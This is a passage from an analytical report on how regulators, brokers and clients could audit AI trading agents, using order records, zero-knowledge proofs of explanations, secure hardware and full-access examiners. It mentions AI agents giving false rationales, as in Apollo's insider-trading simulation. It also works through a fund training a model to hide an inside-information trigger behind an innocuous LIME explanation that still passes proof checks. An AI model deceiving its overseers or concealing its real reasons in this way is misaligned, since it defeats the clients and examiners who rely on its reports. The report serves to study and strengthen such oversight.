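Retail investors can now also use AI agents that neither the broker nor a regulator has examined. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that brokers consider how to track agents' actions and where to involve people. These suggestions are not binding, but brokers must already supervise their business and keep records that FINRA can inspect. FINRA also requires brokers' employees to register if they are mainly responsible for designing algorithmic strategies for trading shares. Like India's research-analyst licence, this requirement makes an identifiable person answerable for an algorithm, but it does not cover the developer of an agent that a customer brings to the broker.

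The American broker Robinhood introduced an agentic trading service in 2026. According to its disclosures, it does not audit the agents that customers connect, but it can compare an agent's instruction with the resulting trade. That comparison would reveal an order that Robinhood had carried out wrongly, but not an instruction that differed from what the customer wanted.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to invest cautiously, and the agent instructs the broker to put $2,000 of a $5,000 account into one technology stock. The broker buys that amount, so the trade matches the instruction. To find out why the agent produced this instruction when asked to be cautious, an investigator would need the customer's request, which the customer may have, as well as the agent's other inputs and a working copy of its model, which the developer may have. The broker may have none of these.

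Brokers could not easily audit every agent, since a customer can switch to another model overnight. They could more easily require each order to include the model's version, a cryptographic hash of its inputs and its stated rationale. The rationale might be false, as it often was in Apollo's insider-trading simulation. But an investigator would know which model and inputs to ask for, and could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the inputs afterwards.

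In India, much would depend on who supplied the agent. If a provider sold it through a broker's API, the broker would be responsible for it, the exchange would have to approve it, and a hidden strategy would need a research report. An agent built by the customer would probably fall below the threshold of 10 orders a second, and the broker would know little more about the reasons for its trades than Robinhood does. In the EU, according to ESMA, a firm that executes orders generated by another market participant's algorithm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA's example involves two firms, so it is less clear how this applies to a retail customer with a chatbot.

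IOSCO's supervisory toolkit of May 2026 classifies systems by the role a person plays in each decision. IOSCO has no power to inspect firms, so the toolkit creates no new right to see a model or a log. National regulators would have to turn it into rules. SEBI's chairman has said that India's AI framework will align with the toolkit, according to Asianet Newsable.

The classification could help regulators decide which records to require. If an agent trades only with the customer's approval, the broker or developer should keep the approval and what the customer saw before giving it. If an agent acts alone, its inputs and the limits on its authority matter more. If an agent trades unless the customer objects, the record should also show when it sent the notice and how long the customer had to respond. A customer who slept through a ten-minute warning did not choose the trade in the same sense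 as one who read and approved the proposal, but the broker's order records would look identical for both.

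## Proving an explanation is correct without revealing the model

A client normally cannot check a fund's explanation of a trade without seeing the model. Checking matters because a model's owner can benefit from making a questionable decision look harmless. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an owner to prove that it computed an explanation as promised while keeping the model's parameters secret. Yadav and colleagues presented the method at a workshop on AI in finance, but they did not build it for trading, and they tested it on small models of income and credit risk.

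A client might want to establish three things about a trade: that a particular model produced it, that the firm computed the explanation correctly, and that the explanation gives the model's real reason. Cryptographic proofs can establish the first two, with some gaps, but not the third.

### Commitments and random checks

The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. Like the fingerprints in a tamper-evident log, it ties the owner to one set of parameters, because finding another set that gives the same string is practically impossible. The commitment must also hide the parameters, so its computation includes a random number that the owner keeps secret. If the string were a plain fingerprint of a position cap between 1% and 10%, an outsider could find the cap by computing the fingerprint of every likely value and looking for a match.

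A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince somebody that a statement about the committed data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023) gives the example of an auditor who verifies that a person filed a tax return correctly without seeing its data. The owner can always prove a true statement and has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted.

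The person checking doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. Many proof systems for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol, which *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For example, a firm might claim that the values of the formula from the Shapley example, 20 + 6a + 2b + 4ab, add up to 100 over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1.

The firm first adds up the two cases for b and sends the checker the result, 42 + 16a. The checker adds the values of this formula at a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 42 + 58 = 100, as claimed. The checker then picks a random value for a, such as 3, at which the formula gives 90. The firm sends the original formula with a set to 3, which is 38 + 14b. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 38 and 52, which add up to 90. The checker then picks a random value for b, such as 5, at which the firm's second formula gives 108,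 and confirms that the original formula gives the same value at a = 3 and b = 5.

If the firm had claimed 101, its first formula would have to be wrong. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a random value drawn from billions of possibilities would almost certainly lead to a mismatch at the end. With 30 inputs instead of two, the sum would cover more than a billion cases, but checking it would take only 30 rounds. When the formula depends on secret parameters, the firm uses its commitment to prove the final value. The messages sent during the rounds can still reveal something about the parameters, so zero-knowledge versions disguise those messages with random numbers.

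### ExpProof step by step

ExpProof's software uses a different protocol, but it also relies on random checks. The owner and the client go through four steps.

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The owner publishes commitments to the model's parameters and to a random number | Using one model for decisions and another for explanations |
| The client sends an input and a second random number | Picking test points that make the explanation look good |
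| The owner returns the decision, an explanation and a proof | Inventing or miscalculating the explanation |
| The client checks the proof against the commitments | Relying on the owner's word |

The owner computes a version of LIME's explanation from 300 altered copies of the input and reports the five input variables with the largest coefficients in LIME's simple formula. The two random numbers together determine the copies. If the owner alone chose the copies, it could try many sets and keep the one that gave the most flattering explanation.

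The proof covers the model's output on the client's input and on all 300 copies. It also has to show that the simple formula is the best fit, but searching for the best fit inside the proof would be slow. The owner therefore searches outside the proof and supplies a second set of numbers, which the proof system uses to calculate a lower limit on the error of any formula of this kind. If the owner's formula has an error of 0.105 and the limit is 0.104, the formula's error is within 0.001 of the lowest possible. The difference between the formula's error and the limit is called the duality gap.

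Yadav and colleagues tested random forests of five or six trees and neural networks with two layers of 16 units each. The networks had fewer than 1,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the Mamba share-price forecaster. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the networks' parameters to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

| Model | Explanation | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
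|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

LIME has nothing to explain when every altered copy of an input leads to the same decision. The capped 4% holding from the earlier example has this problem. It stays at 4% until the forecast falls below 2%, so LIME's explanation could be that no input matters, and the firm could prove that explanation correct. BorderLIME instead searches in several directions for a nearby point where the decision changes, then explains the model there.

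Other explanations can also be proved correct. *ZK-Value* (2026) gives similar proofs for scores, related to Shapley values, that measure how much each training record is worth to a model.

Even when the proof is zero-knowledge, the explanation itself can reveal details of the model. If a fund's model is a weighted sum of a few inputs, one accurate explanation largely gives the weights away. ExpProof also assumes that the client knows the input and the model's general design, but many funds keep their data as secret as their models.

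### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

Suppose one input to a fund's model encodes inside information. The fund has trained the model to buy on that input when the rest of the data resemble a real market day, and to follow momentum otherwise. LIME tests the model on altered copies of the market data, and because it changes each price separately, many of the copies don't resemble a real market day. The model follows momentum on those copies, so the explanation lists momentum as the main reason for the purchase. The proof of this false explanation is still valid, because the fund used the same committed model throughout and did the arithmetic correctly.

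Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop an owner from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that the owner followed a declared training procedure. This would help if the declaration had to include the training objective, because any extra term rewarding innocuous explanations would then be visible.

An honest firm can mislead its clients in the same way, because LIME can divide credit arbitrarily among prices that move together. The researchers measured how often LIME's simple formula agreed with the model on new points near the input, but the client's proof does not include this score. Adding it would not expose the fund's trick if the new points were as artificial as the original ones.

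The client could learn more by choosing the tests. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a language model commits to it before an auditor picks the test texts, so the owner cannot train the model to do well on them. The owner then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations on 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

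A client of the fund could wait for the commitment in the same way, then send two realistic market days that differ only in the suspicious input and ask for a proved output for each. If the model bought on one day and not on the other, the client would have good evidence that the input mattered. That evidence would come from the choice of test, because the proofs would guarantee only that the committed model produced both outputs.

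### RockyBot and other trading uses

In October 2022 the start-up Modulus Labs launched RockyBot, a bot that traded ether for USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The company's *RockyBot* documentation describes a three-layer neural network that uses price changes over the past 35 hours to predict the change over the next hour. The bot ran on StarkNet, a network that does computations for the Ethereum blockchain. According to Dujmovic's *On-Chain AI May Be the Future of Crypto*, StarkNet turned every trading decision into a proof and sent it to Ethereum for checking.

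RockyBot's proofs support the first of the three claims, that a particular model made the decision. *Building an AI On-Chain* (glaze, 2022) describes how a program on Ethereum held the money and carried out the trades, so the link from decision to trade was also public. The prices came from an outside service, and a proof that the network had processed them correctly would not reveal that a price was wrong. RockyBot gave no explanations. A proof also does not show whether a decision is good, and Modulus Labs warned that its models would "grossly overfit" the training data, learning quirks that do not recur.

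Commercial use has mostly stayed close to this example. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) finds that early adoption is concentrated in blockchain applications. In November 2025 zkVerify, which sells proof checking, described a system for proving that an AI fund traded on legitimate venues and stayed within its declared strategy and risk limits. This is a vendor's account, and it concerns compliance, so a fund could prove that no holding exceeded 4% without explaining why it chose any of them.

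*Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks* (2025), a report on a series of trading contests, proposes that developers use proofs to show funds how well an agent performed on past data or in simulated live trading, without handing over the agent. Such a proof could confirm the reported profit, but the developer might have tried many agents and proved only the results of the luckiest one.

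### What a proved decision costs

Proving a computation takes far longer than doing it. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT, an earlier system, needed 147.7 seconds to prove what the small language model GPT-2 computed in 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.8 times faster by splitting the proof into parts and working on them at the same time. Other systems handle much larger models, but they ran on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

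| System | Size of model | Length of text | Time to prove | Hides the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 0.1 billion parameters | 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

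The zkLLM figures come from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the third system and describes the fourth, which Anthropic developed. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. In September 2026, *Beyond Training*, a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, judged the overhead of such proofs for leading models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. None of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product.

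Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. A language model that decided every two and a half minutes, like those in Alpha Arena, would make 576 decisions a day. If each involved 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost about $37 a day. That would be negligible for a hedge fund, but it would equal 0.37% of one of the contest's $10,000 accounts every day.

Proving an explanation would cost far more than proving a single output. ExpProof's method requires a proved output for each of 300 altered inputs. At Solberg's price, these proofs would cost about $19, and producing them one at a time on one processor would take almost eight hours. A firm could do this for a disputed trade, but not for every trade.

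Sable is also unsuitable for secret models, because each proof reveals a little about the parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them, which the agent in the example would reach in five weeks. FlashProve keeps the parameters hidden, but by default it checks only the most likely token after the text. That could cover a one-word answer such as "buy", but not a written rationale.

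The proved model may also differ from the one a firm normally runs. Proof systems need whole-number arithmetic, and Sable's whole-number version of a language model chose the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. If a fund traded with the ordinary version but proved the whole-number one, its proof would be valid, but for a model that sometimes decides differently. To avoid this, the fund would have to trade with the whole-number version.

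### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. A client who checks the signature learns which program ran without seeing it. If the program includes the explanation method, the signature also supports the claim that the explanation came from that method.

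This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and already available. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends it for language models that assess grant applications, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a complementary line of research for now. A fund could run all 300 of LIME's altered cases this way without proving each one.

In exchange, as Xia and colleagues point out, the client has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the software that runs the protected area. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the declared protections of Nvidia's H100 chip do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more in trading than in many other settings, because a fund that keeps the machine in its own building has both a motive and an opportunity to tamper with it. Putting the machine in an independent data centre would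 reduce the opportunity.

Someone must also keep a list of approved fingerprints, because a valid signature on an unapproved model doesn't help a client. The grant-evaluation paper warns of a conflict of interest if the organisation that runs the system also keeps the list. Even a well-kept list would not catch the fund that trades on inside information, because secure hardware would run the fund's approved model correctly and sign the misleading explanation.

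### An examiner with full access

A proof or a hardware signature assures the client that the right model answered, but beyond that the client can do little more than send queries. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures more effectively, study how the model computes its answers and retrain it to see what changes. Code, documents and training data help the auditor decide what to test. An examiner with this access might discover the fund's trick in an afternoon by reading the training objective.

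Firms can reply that such access is dangerous. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system, and that queries carry fewer risks than stronger access. Queries are easy to repeat, and the paper says their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For a secretive trading firm, that guarantee holds only if the model the auditor queries is the one that trades, which a commitment and a proof can establish.

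Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. A trading firm could have the examiner sign a confidentiality agreement and work on its premises, on a computer with no outside connection. The examiner would still leave with a general understanding of the strategy, so a firm would reasonably refuse anyone who also worked for its competitors.

The other objection is that an examination takes much more work. A skilled examiner may need weeks, whereas a client's computer can check one of ExpProof's proofs in a fraction of a second. But all of a fund's clients can rely on the same examination, and some of the work can be reduced. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes a way to check a firm's calculation of how its training data shaped a model. The examiner has to retrain some models, but the number does not grow with the size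 of the dataset.

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Roy and colleagues had every parameter of their Mamba model and at first misread what it had learned. But an examiner with full access can run experiments that might refute an explanation, including ones the firm did not anticipate.

A firm could combine the two approaches. The examiner would study the model once and publish a commitment to it, and the firm would then attach to each trade a proof that the same model made the decision. Clients would not have to trust the firm to keep using the model the examiner saw.

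Retraining would break this link, because new parameters need a new commitment. The firm could instead have the examiner approve the retraining procedure, then prove that each update followed it. Xia and colleagues report that for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.
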